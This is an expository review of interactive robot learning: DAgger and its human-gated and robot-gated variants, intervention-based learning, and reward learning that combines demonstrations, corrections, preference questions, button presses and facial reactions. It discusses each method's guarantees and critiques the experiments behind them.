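Ross and colleagues prove that after roughly uT rounds, at least one of the policies meets the uTε bound to within a constant. Here ε is the error of the best single policy on all the states collected. If no policy of the chosen type can copy the expert in those states, ε stays high and the guarantee is weak.

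One test of DAgger used a racing game in which a human expert steered a kart round a track that floats in space. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps, because the expert's laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after 5 rounds of training and never fell off after 15. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned policy often got stuck right up against obstacles, a position the program never got into. Policies trained with DAgger also got stuck there in early rounds, but the program labelled those positions with the actions it would take, and the policies learned to get out.

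### When cloning is good enough

Later work has shown that the T²ε bound is too pessimistic for some tasks and too optimistic for others. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) attribute the T² factor partly to how the older analysis counts errors. They analyse cloning with the *logarithmic loss*, which penalises a policy heavily for giving a low probability to what the expert did. If the expert always acts the same way in the same state, and the robot uses a single policy throughout, one that could match the expert exactly, the gap between the robot's performance and the expert's grows only in proportion to T. Under these conditions, no interactive method can do better in general. They still expect interaction to help in practice, for reasons this analysis leaves out.

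Robots often fail to meet these conditions because many of their actions are continuous. A policy can copy a chess move exactly, but its copy of a steering angle will always be slightly off. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) presents control problems in which small copying errors grow exponentially with the length of the task. This happens even in stable systems, where the effects of a disturbance die out by themselves. The result covers every method that learns only from recordings and produces a smooth policy without randomness.

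Many current robots use more complex policies. Some carry out a short sequence of actions before looking again (*action chunking*), and others sample their actions from a generative model (a *diffusion policy*). Simchowitz and colleagues found that both techniques slowed the growth of errors in simulation, and they proved that demonstrations with enough variety can prevent it. But they also proved that if the system itself may be unstable, no method that learns from recordings alone can rule out exponential growth. This is the strongest theoretical argument for having a person teach while the robot acts.

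The expert's own slips are another reason to teach this way. If a person slips at random on 5% of steps, fewer than 1 in 100 demonstrations of a 100-step task will be free of slips. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers a learner that has to do as well as the expert would without the slips. If it learns from recordings, the number of demonstrations it needs can grow exponentially with the length of the task. If it can ask the expert about the states it reaches itself, the number grows only polynomially. The experiments used arithmetic problems and language models, so nobody has yet shown how large the benefit is for a robot with a human teacher.

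### Who decides when to hand over control

DAgger demands a lot of work from the teacher. Each lap in the racing experiment produced about 1,000 states, so 20 rounds required around 20,000 steering labels. The expert also has to give these labels while the robot is driving. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) argues that this makes the labels worse, because people steer by feeling how the car responds. If the expert's steering has no effect on the car, they feel no response. If control switches at random between the expert and the robot, the car seems to respond late, and people overcorrect. DAgger can also be dangerous, since a half-trained policy is controlling a real vehicle.

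In human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger), the robot drives until the person judges that it has entered an unsafe state. The person then takes control, steers back to safety without interruption, and hands control back. The robot adds only this recovery to its training data.

Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. Every method started with a policy cloned from 10,000 labelled steps, then added up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. On the test drives, the cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times, DAgger's policy had one collision and left the road once, and HG-DAgger's had no collisions and stayed on the road. These numbers are far too small to rank the methods, and Kelly and colleagues say the results only make HG-DAgger a good candidate for more testing. They also warn that it is unsuitable where a person can't quickly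 notice danger and react.

In a *robot-gated* method, the robot decides when to hand over. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021), for example, bases this decision on how novel and risky the situation is. The person doesn't have to watch all the time, which matters if one person supervises several robots. But the robot may not recognise that it is in trouble, and it may hand over at an awkward moment for the person. Spencer and colleagues argue that sudden requests for single actions are more tiring than uninterrupted control and can make the robot's motion unstable. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) also notes that constant switching makes it hard for experts to correct a robot.

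The two approaches can be combined. Kelly and colleagues trained several neural networks on the same data and measured the robot's doubt by how much the networks disagreed. They set the threshold for too much doubt based on how high it was when people had taken over. In simulation, the car had one-twelfth as many collisions per metre when it started from states below this threshold as when it started from states above it. A robot could use this method to learn from takeovers when to ask for help.

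Takeovers don't fix every failure of a cloned policy. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) gave simulated robot arms three rounds of HG-DAgger, with 40 corrections per round, on a task that involved screwing a leg into a table. The corrections mostly fixed missed insertions and problems with the screwing. They did not stop some robots from repeatedly lining up the leg without inserting it. The demonstrator, a program written to imitate human habits, had paused and realigned the leg according to a hidden count, but the robot's policy received only the last two camera frames. The corrections came from the same demonstrator and had the same flaw. Giving the policy a longer memory helped more than the corrections did. Zeng and colleagues conclude that accumulating errors matter, but that the mismatch in memory between demonstrator and policy mattered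 more in their experiments.

### Expert Intervention Learning

HG-DAgger discards everything the robot did before the takeover, although the timing of a takeover also contains information. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) uses the whole drive. It requires the robot only to drive well enough that the expert has no reason to step in, rather than to match the expert everywhere.

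The robot learns a score Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s. The score works like a cost, so lower is better, and the robot always picks the action with the lowest score. A fixed threshold B separates good enough from bad. Each takeover then gives three kinds of constraint:

- While the person leaves the robot alone: Q(s, a) ≤ B.
- In the last stretch before the takeover: Q(s, a) > B.
- During the recovery, for every alternative a′ to the person's action a: Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′).

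Suppose the robot drives 60 steps before the person grabs the wheel and steers for 10. Spencer and colleagues set B to 0 and counted the last 15 of the robot's steps as bad. The first 45 steps therefore have to score 0 or less, and the next 15 more than 0. Each of the person's 10 actions only has to score lower than the alternatives in the same state. These actions can still score above 0, because the car may already be in a bad state, such as a skid, when the person takes over.

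The robot usually can't satisfy all the constraints at once, so each violation adds a penalty. If an approved action scores 0.3, the penalty is 0.3, but if it scores −0.2, there is no penalty. A similar penalty applies when a bad action scores below the threshold, or when an alternative scores lower than the person's own action. After each round, the robot chooses the scoring function with the smallest total penalty on all the data so far.

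#### What the guarantee covers

After N rounds, at least one of the policies satisfies

average penalty on its own drives ≤ ε_N + γ_N

Here ε_N is the average penalty of the best single scoring function, chosen with hindsight over all the rounds. The term γ_N is the *regret*, the robot's extra average penalty from having to choose each function before the next round's data arrived. It shrinks towards zero as training continues.

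The proof assumes that the penalties are convex, meaning roughly that they have no misleading local minima. This holds if Q is a weighted sum of fixed features, but not for most neural networks. The guarantee is also useful only if ε_N is small, which requires at least one of the available scoring functions to fit the person's behaviour.

A low penalty means that the robot's behavior agrees with the labels. The labels reflect what the person wants only if the person has a stable idea of what is good enough, leaves the robot alone whenever it meets that standard, and takes over as soon as it doesn't. The proof can't establish these assumptions, and it gives no upper bound on the number of collisions.

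Spencer and colleagues also prove that the first two constraints alone are enough for a guarantee of this kind. A robot could therefore learn from someone who only presses a stop button and never shows it what to do. Recoveries alone are not enough. Suppose one road at a junction leads to trouble and the other doesn't, and whenever the robot takes the bad road, the person takes over and steers it out. A robot trained only on these recoveries can copy them perfectly and still take the bad road every time. The warning is fair, but HG-DAgger would face an easier problem in real use, because Kelly and colleagues begin with full demonstrations, which could show the robot which road to take.

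#### The driving experiments

Spencer and colleagues tested the method on a one-tenth-scale car that chose its path from a library of 64 short manoeuvres. In simulation, the car learned from less data with this method than with cloning, DAgger or HG-DAgger, on both a straight hallway and a sharp right turn. But the simulated expert took over when a score of the same form as the car's own crossed a threshold, so the method's assumptions were true by design.

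A person then supervised the physical car on the right turn. The first two columns of numbers show how many steps it took until the car reliably avoided collisions. The other two describe its driving after 24 rounds. Jerkiness measures how abruptly the steering changed.

| Method | Steps driven by the person | Total steps | Jerkiness | Mean distance to obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | more than 1,680 | more than 1,680 | 0.0090 | 0.341 m |
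| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 | 0.437 m |
| Expert Intervention Learning | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 | 0.396 m |
| The person | – | – | 0.0114 | 0.675 m |

Cloning never learned to avoid collisions. HG-DAgger learned to do so fastest, with half the total driving that Expert Intervention Learning needed, and kept slightly further from obstacles. Expert Intervention Learning produced much smoother driving, close to the person's own. Spencer and colleagues explain that HG-DAgger's data consisted largely of abrupt recoveries, so the car learned to drive abruptly. This explanation is plausible, and it implies that the car learned something about style from the stretches when the person did not take over. But the experiment doesn't show that those stretches helped it learn to avoid collisions faster. It also involved only one corner and a person who had been told to take over as consistently as possible.

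### Modelling the decision to step in

A fixed threshold ignores the fact that taking over requires effort. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE* (short for model-based intervention learning), treat the takeover as a decision. The person usually has to make it before seeing the robot's next action, so it depends on what they expect the robot to do:

P(take over) = Φ(value of the person's own action − expected value of the robot's action − c)

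In this formula, a higher value is better, and c is the effort of taking over. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. For example, Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is 84% and Φ(−1) is 16%. The full model averages over the actions the person might take.

Korkmaz and Bıyık give the example of a robot that moves quickly towards a jar at the edge of a kitchen counter. Suppose c is 2. If the jar is glass, the person's own action might be worth 3 more than the action they expect from the robot, so they take over with probability Φ(1), or 84%. If the jar is plastic, the difference might be only 1, and the probability falls to 16%. If the robot is doing as well as the person would, the probability is about 2%.

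Given these numbers, how much a robot can learn from silence also depends on the jar. Near the glass jar, silence is about six times as likely when the robot is doing well as when it is about to hit the jar. Near the plastic jar, it is only 1.2 times as likely, so the robot can learn almost nothing from it. Expert Intervention Learning would count silence as approval in both cases.

The robot trains two neural networks together, one for its policy and one to estimate what the person expects the robot to do. Half of the training objective rewards correct predictions of when the person takes over, and the other half rewards copying the person's actions during the takeover. Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that the person chooses actions by the exponential formula, so differences in value equal differences in the logarithms of the action probabilities. The robot therefore needs no separate estimate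 of the values.

MILE matched or beat five other methods on four simulated tasks, but the simulated people took over according to MILE's own formula. The test on a physical arm is better evidence because a real person chose when to take over. The arm had to push an eight-sided block through a matching hole, starting from a policy that couldn't do it. After four rounds of three attempts each, it succeeded 80% of the time. The comparison methods, including HG-DAgger, improved little.

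Korkmaz and Bıyık then asked 10 people aged 20 to 28 to supervise the same task. Their model predicted takeovers better than a neural network trained on the earlier rounds, and better than always predicting that nobody would step in. The second comparison is a low bar, since people took over 30–40% of the time. The model also considers only the current moment, so it can't represent someone who sees a problem coming and waits to find out whether the robot will fix it. (The section on people who teach on purpose describes how real supervisors time their takeovers.)

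### When silence is not approval

Both methods work best with a supervisor who watches closely and reacts quickly. Suppose a driver is looking at a phone and takes control 40 steps after the car starts to go wrong. With the settings that Spencer and colleagues used, the robot marks the last 15 steps before the takeover as bad and the 25 bad steps before those as good enough. Marking a longer window as bad would fix this, but it would also mark good driving as bad whenever the driver reacted promptly. Spencer and colleagues could use a short window because their expert reacted quickly.

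Expert Intervention Learning also cannot treat silence as weak evidence. Suppose a supervisor stops a dangerous move nine times and misses it once. If the robot could score that move separately from all others, a score of exactly B would reduce the penalty for all ten labels to zero. The same score would work if the supervisor had stopped the move once and missed it nine times, so it wouldn't show how often the supervisor had objected. In practice, the robot scores similar moves together, so a missed mistake can also affect the scores of moves that the supervisor judged correctly.

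Two of Spencer and colleagues' experiments come close to testing this problem. One varied how readily a simulated expert stepped in. An expert who stepped in too eagerly wasted effort, because the robot rarely got into the situations it needed to learn from. A very passive expert gave so little feedback that the robot failed to learn. However, this passive expert applied the same low standard everywhere, so it was lenient rather than inattentive. In the other experiment, a simulated car learned to drive from images under an expert program that often gave very different scores to states that looked alike, so some bad states counted as good and some good states as bad. Expert Intervention Learning and HG-DAgger both learned quickly at first and then stopped improving. Spencer and colleagues expect a novice human to have a similar effect.

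MILE can model a supervisor who is reluctant to step in by using a higher c. This doesn't describe a supervisor who is looking away, because they miss even the worst mistakes, which a reluctant person would still react to. Suppose a supervisor watches 60% of the time and stops every mistake they see. They would stay silent during 40% of mistakes, however serious, so silence is only 2.5 times as likely when the robot is doing well as when it is making a mistake. Fifty silent steps while they look away should count only once, like repeated video frames of one frown.

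People may also stay silent for reasons unrelated to attention, like the dog trainers in Loftin and colleagues' experiments who let wrong actions pass. HG-DAgger learns nothing from silence, so it can't count such silence as approval, but it still lacks examples of early recovery when the supervisor is slow to take over. It is therefore the safer choice when nobody can tell whether the supervisor is watching, even if the robot ends up driving less smoothly.

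## Experiments that combine signals, with simulated and real people

In theory, a second signal helps whenever it rules out possibilities that the first does not. This is hard to test fairly because a robot that learns from two signals usually has more data than a robot that learns from one. A fair test either keeps the amount of teaching equal or adds a signal that requires no extra effort from the person.

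### A demonstration followed by questions

*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) combines demonstrations with preference comparisons in a method called DemPref. A demonstration contains a lot of information, but it is imprecise if the person finds the robot hard to steer. A comparison is more precise, but it provides at most one bit of information because it has only two possible answers. DemPref uses demonstrations to estimate roughly what the person wants, then uses comparisons to refine that estimate.

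The robot scores a trajectory by a weighted sum of *features*, measurable properties such as the height of its gripper above the table. Designers choose the features in advance, and the robot learns the weights. It uses the choice formula to find which weights would make the demonstrations likely, then updates this estimate after each answer. In most of their experiments, Bıyık and colleagues set β to 0.02 for demonstrations and 1 for answers, so the robot allows for very clumsy steering. Other researchers trust demonstrations far more. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, for example, generally assumes that a demonstration is the best possible one by the person's own standards.

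The robot also has to decide what to ask. An older method, volume removal, looks for pairs of trajectories where the robot can't predict the answer. Bıyık and colleagues proved that by this standard no question is better than showing the person the same trajectory twice, which is useless. Their alternative, *information gain*, also considers how sure the person will be:

value of a question = robot's uncertainty about the answer − person's uncertainty when answering

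Suppose the robot that carries coffee past a laptop thinks its owner is equally likely to prefer the short route or the detour. Its uncertainty about the answer is 1 bit. If the owner's favourite route is worth 1 more than the other, they will pick it with probability 73%. That leaves 0.84 bits of uncertainty in their choice, so the question gives the robot 0.16 bits of information. If the favourite is worth 5 more, they will pick it with probability 99.3%, and the question gives 0.94 bits. Asking about two identical routes gives no information. The robot therefore favours questions that it can't answer but the person easily can. It stops asking when the burden on the person, such as the time taken, would outweigh the value of the answer even for the best question.

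In tests with 15 people using simulators and 12 using a physical robot arm, participants rated these questions easier to answer than those from volume removal. But an easy question can still give people the wrong idea about the robot. *Here's What I've Learned* (2022) points out that people may find a robot's most informative questions arbitrary and misleading. A robot asks about what it doesn't know, so someone who sees only the questions may not realise how much it has already learned.

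#### Does the order matter?

Bıyık and colleagues proved that a robot that chooses questions by information gain learns at least as much if it collects demonstrations before asking questions as it does in the reverse order. A demonstration provides the same information whenever it arrives, but the robot can ask better questions once it has seen one. The proof holds for a single question. For a series, it also assumes that picking the best question each time yields at least as much total information as in the reverse order, and they acknowledge that picking questions this way has no theoretical guarantee.

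In simulations with one demonstration and 15 questions, putting the demonstration first was consistently but only slightly better. Having a demonstration at all mattered much more. With one demonstration, a robot needed 10 questions to reach the accuracy that, without any, took 30 questions in a driving task, 35 in the Lunar Lander game and 20 with a robot arm.

More demonstrations didn't always help. On the arm task, a robot that started with three demonstrations learned more slowly than a robot that started with one. Bıyık and colleagues explain that good demonstrations are harder to give on this task, and that several poor ones make the robot more confident in the wrong weights.

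#### DemPref with real people

Fifteen people then taught a physical robot arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding a block. Each person taught it once with five demonstrations, given by steering the arm with a keyboard, and once with DemPref, using one demonstration and answers to 15 questions. The arm then attempted the task in a rearranged scene. Participants judged that it did the task better after training with DemPref, and they preferred DemPref for future use. Both differences were statistically significant.

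Many participants had trouble with the keyboard, which affected what the robot learned from demonstrations alone. In several cases, the robot gave so much weight to avoiding the block that it never reached for the goal.

The study suggests that questions can make up for poor demonstrations. It doesn't show that adding a demonstration improves on questions alone, because no participant taught the robot with only questions. Participants also didn't rate DemPref as easier to use. The robot still chose its questions by volume removal and took about 45 seconds to produce each one, and several participants complained about the wait.

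### Letting the robot choose the type of question

DemPref always collects demonstrations first and comparisons afterwards. *INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2023) lets the robot choose at each step whether to request a demonstration, a comparison, a correction or a good/bad rating. The robot calculates the information gain of the best question of each type and asks whichever scores highest.

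To compare the types, INQUIRE translates every answer into a set of accepted trajectories and a set of rejected ones:

| Feedback | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | the trajectory the person shows | every other possible trajectory |
| Comparison | the trajectory the person picks | the other one |
| Correction | the corrected trajectory | the robot's original |
| "Good" | the robot's trajectory | every other possible trajectory |
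| "Bad" | every other possible trajectory | the robot's trajectory |

The designer can also assign a cost to each type of feedback. Fitzgerald and colleagues used 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a comparison and 5 for a rating. INQUIRE divides the information gain by the logarithm of the cost, so a demonstration, with four times the cost of a rating, needs only 1.9 times as much information gain to be chosen over it.

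INQUIRE was tested with a simulated teacher on four problems. When all types of feedback were assumed to take the same effort, it usually asked for one demonstration and then switched to comparisons, much as DemPref does. In one problem where demonstrations were unavailable, it asked for 14 to 18 corrections before it switched. When the effort differed between types, it asked for more ratings. On average, INQUIRE learned better than DemPref and better than robots that used only one type of feedback. Its lead was clearest when the robot had to ask every question from the same starting position, where a second demonstration would look nearly the same as the first.

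The comparison with DemPref is not quite fair, because Fitzgerald and colleagues used the version that chooses questions by volume removal. Some of INQUIRE's advantage may come from asking better comparison questions rather than from choosing between question types.

The experiments also included no human teachers. The simulated teacher never made mistakes, and INQUIRE used the same β of 20 for every type of feedback. Fitzgerald and colleagues point out that people's mistakes differ by type of feedback. A slightly clumsy demonstration may still show how to do the task, whereas pressing the wrong button gives the robot the opposite signal from the one the person meant. INQUIRE might choose different questions if it accounted for these differences.

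### Demonstrations, corrections and comparisons in one learner

DemPref and INQUIRE need a designer to list the right features. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) instead trains neural networks to score the robot's states directly.

Their method turns all feedback into comparisons. When a person demonstrates a path, the software generates many slightly bent copies of it and trains the networks to score the original higher than the copies. A corrected stretch of movement has to score higher than both the robot's original movement and bent copies of the correction. If the person compares two trajectories, the preferred one has to score higher. The robot then calculates the path with the highest score, so it doesn't have to learn by trial and error next to a person. The method works only if people's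 movements are usually better than random variations on them. If someone demonstrates badly, some of the bent copies may be improvements, and the networks will learn to score them lower than the original.

Mehta and Losey began with 15 simulated people who taught a robot arm to carry coffee. In one task, the arm had to keep the cup close to the table, and in the other it had to avoid passing over a laptop. Each version of the method received six pieces of feedback. The version with two demonstrations, two corrections and two comparisons had significantly lower *regret* (how far the robot's behaviour falls short of the best possible reward) than every version with only one or two types of feedback.

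This is the clearest evidence for mixing signals, because the learning method and the amount of feedback stayed the same. Timing may explain part of the result. The robot received all its demonstrations at once but could learn from each correction before the next, and Mehta and Losey think this is why corrections worked well. But timing can't explain all of it, because six corrections alone had the same advantage and still did worse than the mixture.

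Fifteen real people also tested the method, in three groups of five that each taught the robot one task. Each person used the mixed method and three other learning methods. The mixed method had lower regret than all three when the robot had to keep its distance from the person. In the other two tasks, it had significantly lower regret than two of the three. Participants also thought it learned the task better than the other methods did.

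However, the competing methods differed both in how they learned and in the feedback they used. The study therefore shows that people can teach a robot successfully with this method, but not that mixing types of feedback caused the success. Participants also did not find it significantly easier to give feedback with the mixed method than with the others.

*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* combines two kinds of correction, pushes on the arm and changes to the scene.

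### More answers, worse behaviour

Combining signals can also make a robot worse. Mehta and Losey compared their method with DemPref on 500 simulated people who taught a robot arm how close to stay to a bowl, a ball and the table. Each person prioritized these three features differently, gave one demonstration and then answered 10 comparisons.

When DemPref had all three features, it learned better than Mehta and Losey's method. They then removed one feature at a time, and DemPref's behaviour got worse as it received more answers. By the end, it did worse than their method, which never had a list of features.

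Suppose DemPref has no feature for the distance to the ball. The robot shows two paths, and the person picks the one that stays further from the ball. If that path is also higher, the robot infers that the person wants it to move high above the table. Each new answer can add to this kind of error.

A second type of feedback can correct random errors in the first, but if the robot lacks the feature that people care about, it will misinterpret both. Bobu and colleagues described this problem for pushes on a robot's arm.

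However, learning without a list of features can work less well than learning with a complete one. In another simulation, people taught a different arm with one demonstration and 19 corrections. When the features were complete, Mehta and Losey's method did about as well as two feature-based methods on one task, worse than one of them on another, and worse than both on the third. With a good list of features, the robot doesn't have to learn what to pay attention to.

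### PIE

In all the experiments so far, people did nothing but teach. Candon and colleagues studied a person who is busy cooking and can press a button now and then. Their method, PIE (Preference learning from Implicit and Explicit feedback), combines the button presses with what the robot infers from the cook's actions.

#### One set of preferences for two workers

The robot and the cook have different actions to choose from. PIE connects them by assuming that the same preferences apply to both:

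reward of the robot's action = progress on the pizza + γ × (w · features of the robot's action)

reward of the cook's action = progress on the pizza + γ × (w · features of the cook's action)

Here w is a list of weights, and the dot means that the robot multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the results. In the pizza task, six of the eight weights are for the order of ingredients, such as cheese before sauce, and two are for how many ingredients may be on the shared workspace at once. The number γ sets how much preferences matter compared with making the pizza. The robot knows which pizza they are making and which features might matter, but it doesn't know w.

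Because w appears in both formulas, the robot can learn what it should do by watching the cook. This assumes that the same preferences guide the cook's actions and what the cook wants from the robot, which would be false for a cook who works messily but wants the robot to keep the workspace tidy.

#### How feedback becomes data

PIE uses INQUIRE's accepted and rejected sets but applies them to single actions. When the cook adds pepperoni, that action goes into the accepted set, and everything else the cook could have done at that moment goes into the rejected set. This happens at every step, whether or not the cook means to teach. When the cook presses "good", the robot's last action goes into the accepted set and its alternatives go into the rejected set. When the cook presses "bad", PIE does the reverse. If the cook doesn't press anything, PIE doesn't treat that as feedback.

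For any candidate weights, the probability of a piece of feedback is

P(feedback) = (sum of exp(β × reward) over accepted actions) ÷ (sum of exp(β × reward) over accepted and rejected actions)

PIE uses the cook's rewards for the cook's actions and the robot's rewards for button presses. Each kind of feedback has its own β. PIE multiplies the probabilities of all the feedback so far to measure how well the weights explain it.

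PIE starts with many random sets of weights. After each step, it adjusts every set to make the feedback more likely, moving the weights towards the features of accepted actions and away from the average features of all available actions. It then averages the sets to get its estimate. Each round of adjustment starts from the previous round's weights, which saves time as feedback accumulates.

The formula considers only the immediate reward of each action. Candon and colleagues consider this reasonable for large steps such as adding an ingredient, but it can mislead the robot when someone is planning ahead. For example, a cook who sends back the cheese to make room for something else may seem not to want cheese yet.

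#### One press of the button

Suppose the robot can fetch pepperoni, cheese or mushrooms. Pepperoni has a reward of 1, the other two have a reward of 0, and β is 1. The exponentials are then 2.72, 1 and 1, which add up to 4.72.

The robot fetches the pepperoni. "Good" covers only the pepperoni, so it has probability 2.72 ÷ 4.72, or 0.58. "Bad" covers the cheese and the mushrooms, so it has probability 2 ÷ 4.72, or 0.42. If the robot had fetched the cheese, "good" would have had probability 0.21 and "bad" 0.79.

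Now suppose the robot doesn't know which of the three ingredients has the reward of 1 and considers them equally likely at first. By Bayes' rule, a "good" after it fetches the pepperoni raises the probability of pepperoni from 33% to 58%. A "bad" lowers it to 21% but doesn't show which of the other two the cook wants. If the cook presses "good" and then adds pepperoni while all three ingredients are within reach, the probability rises to 79% without another button press.

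A careful cook would never press "bad" when the robot has made the best choice, but in this example PIE gives this a probability of 42% when β = 1. The probability falls to about 1 in 11,000 when β = 10. It rises to 64% when β = 0.1, because two actions count as accepted after "bad" and only one after "good". The probabilities also depend on the number of alternatives. With nine zero-reward alternatives instead of two, the probability of "good" at β = 1 would fall from 0.58 to 0.23, although the robot's choice would be just as good.

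#### Results in simulation

Candon and colleagues simulated 100 cooks with randomly chosen preferences, who each made 10 pizzas with the robot. The final error, measured as the distance between the weights the robot had learned and the true ones, was 0.15 with both kinds of feedback, 0.25 with buttons alone and 0.24 with the cook's actions alone. The combination's advantage was statistically significant.

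These figures are averages over three values of β (0.1, 1 and 10), which set how consistently the simulated cook acted and how reliable the robot assumed all the feedback to be. The combination had lower errors when β was 1 or 10, at 0.08 and 0.09. The worst result was an error of 0.44, for buttons alone with β = 0.1. The simulated cook never pressed the wrong button, but the robot treated the presses as nearly random and so learned little from them.

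Another simulation tested what happens if the robot is wrong about β. Error rose significantly when the robot misjudged how consistently the cook acted. It rose most when the cook's true β was 1 and the robot assumed 10, which makes the robot treat the cook's slips as deliberate choices. A wrong β for the buttons had less effect, raising the average error from 0.10 to 0.12. A robot with the wrong β for the cook's actions did worse than one with the right β, even if its β for the buttons was better.

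#### Results with 21 people

Twenty-one people, 16 of them students, then each made three pizzas with a physical robot arm. They could press two illuminated buttons to give feedback. A small tabletop robot spoke to them during the task and occasionally reminded them to use the buttons.

To measure error, the researchers needed to know each person's true preferences. They asked participants to choose preferences from a list and used hypothetical situations to check that participants understood their choices. This provides a correct answer to test against, but someone following a preference chosen from a list may not behave like someone who has always cooked that way.

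| | Both | Buttons alone | Cook's actions alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation: error after 10 pizzas | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Real people: error after 3 pizzas | 0.849 | 1.005 | 0.911 |
| Real people: conflicts | 36% | 47% | 33% |

The combination again had the lowest error, but the differences were small and not statistically significant overall (p = 0.07). If the kind of feedback had no effect, differences at least this large would still appear about 7% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold. Buttons alone did significantly worse than the average of all three conditions (p = 0.037), but Candon and colleagues did not test the conditions against one another, and they advise caution about the findings.

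The last row of the table shows how often a robot using the learned weights would choose an action other than the best one. By this measure, the cook's actions alone did slightly better than the combination, even though the combination included everything the robot had learned from those actions. The gap of three percentage points is well within the margin of error, so there is no clear evidence that adding the buttons to the cook's actions made the robot's behaviour worse, and no sign that it helped. A lower error in the weights doesn't guarantee better behaviour, because only some mistakes in the weights change what the robot does.

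The robot also didn't adapt while people were cooking. Candon and colleagues ran all three versions of the learning method afterwards on the same recordings, so the study can't show whether people would notice an improvement or need to press the buttons less.

### Why the advantage shrank

The simulation closely matched PIE's assumptions. A program chose the cook's actions with the same exponential formula that PIE uses to interpret them, and in the main comparison PIE had the correct β. The program also pressed a button after each of the robot's actions. These button presses were never wrong, because the program could calculate the reward of every alternative.

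Real people press buttons less often and for less predictable reasons than simulated people. This may explain why buttons alone did about as well as the cook's actions in simulation but had the highest error with real people. Participants had to take actions to make a pizza, but they didn't have to press the buttons.

The robot also had only three pizzas to learn from, instead of ten. It didn't know anyone's β, so Candon and colleagues estimated both coefficients for each person from a single practice pizza, which the participant made with a simple preference. The simulations suggest that poor estimates would increase the error, especially if the robot overestimated how consistently the person acted. For future work, Candon and colleagues propose learning β together with the preferences.

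It is unclear how much each difference contributed. Researchers could find out by making the simulation more realistic one step at a time. For example, they could stop it after three pizzas or delete most of the button presses. If the advantage disappears with fewer presses, the robot may need better reminders. If it disappears only when the cook stops following the exponential formula, the robot needs a better model of people.

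Implicit signals can still be useful when they are noisy. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) reports that feedback from brain signals supported robot learning even with people whose signals the software read less accurately.

### What simulated teachers can and cannot show

With simulated teachers, researchers can change one thing at a time. For example, they can remove a single feature from the robot's model and measure the effect on 500 teachers, which would not be possible in a study with real people.

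Simulations are most convincing when they break one of the method's own assumptions. The tests with a missing feature and a wrong β both did this and revealed serious problems. A method that fails with a patient, consistent simulated teacher is unlikely to do better with a real person.

Simulations tend to leave out mistakes that affect several signals at once. For example, a participant in the pizza study who misremembers their chosen preference will probably follow the wrong one both when cooking and when pressing the buttons, and PIE will count this one mistake as separate pieces of evidence.

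Simulated teachers also give whatever feedback the experimenter has planned, while real people have their own ideas about how to teach. In Mehta and Losey's study, participants using two of the competing methods could correct part of the robot's movement instead of demonstrating the whole task again. After the first two demonstrations, the robot was still far from doing what they wanted, so they all kept giving full demonstrations. A simulation can't predict such choices unless its designers already know how people make them.

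Experiments with simulated teachers also don't measure how much effort teaching takes a person. The effort values INQUIRE assigned to different types of feedback were only examples, and a simulated teacher can't show whether people would mind waiting 45 seconds for a question.

These gaps can also make a combination look worse than it is. In the DemPref study, Bıyık and colleagues chose the numbers of demonstrations and questions so that a simulated teacher would do about as well with five demonstrations as with one demonstration and 15 questions. Real people judged their results clearly better with the combination. The simulated teacher had no trouble steering the robot, so the questions were less necessary.

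Mehta and Losey suggest that future work could use this kind of difference between signals to detect a person's limitations. Someone who can't reach the far side of a table will stop the robot's arm too early in every demonstration, but they can still watch two attempts and say which one got to the right place. If the answers consistently disagree with the demonstrations, the robot could learn which signal to trust.

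## Laboratory studies of faces, gaze and brain signals

The cook's actions in the pizza study were fairly easy to interpret because PIE could list everything else the cook might have done at that moment. Nobody can write such a list for a frown, so researchers who work with faces and brain activity usually start with events whose value they already know. They record how people react to these events and train software to predict the values from the reactions. A robot can then use the software to estimate the value of events whose value is unknown, based on how people react to them.

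### EMPATHIC

In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues had 17 people, mostly computer science students, watch a simulated taxi drive around a grid. The taxi earned $6 for picking up a passenger, lost $1 for hitting a roadblock and lost $5 for hitting a parked car. Each participant started with $12 in poker chips, paid $4 to lease a taxi for each of three sessions, and gained or lost chips as it drove. This gave participants a reason to care about the taxi, and the researchers knew what every event was worth to them.

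The taxi drove badly by design, repeatedly choosing at random whether to go after passengers, roadblocks or parked cars. Participants knew the researchers were recording their reactions, but not that software would learn from those reactions. In earlier studies, researchers had asked people to teach with facial expressions, which makes the expressions explicit feedback.

#### Whether people could read the faces

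Before relying on a neural network, six of the researchers tried the task themselves. They watched recordings of the participants' faces next to a version of the game in which coloured blocks hid what the objects were. They then ranked the three kinds of object from best to worst.

The researchers scored these rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for the correct order, −1 for the reverse order and 0 on average for guessing. For three objects, τ is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by three.

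Five of the six observers did better than guessing on average, but only one by a statistically significant margin. That person's average τ was 0.57, meaning they got about 78% of the pairs right. The average for all six was 0.21, or about 60% of the pairs. The faces therefore contained useful information, but most observers could use little of it.

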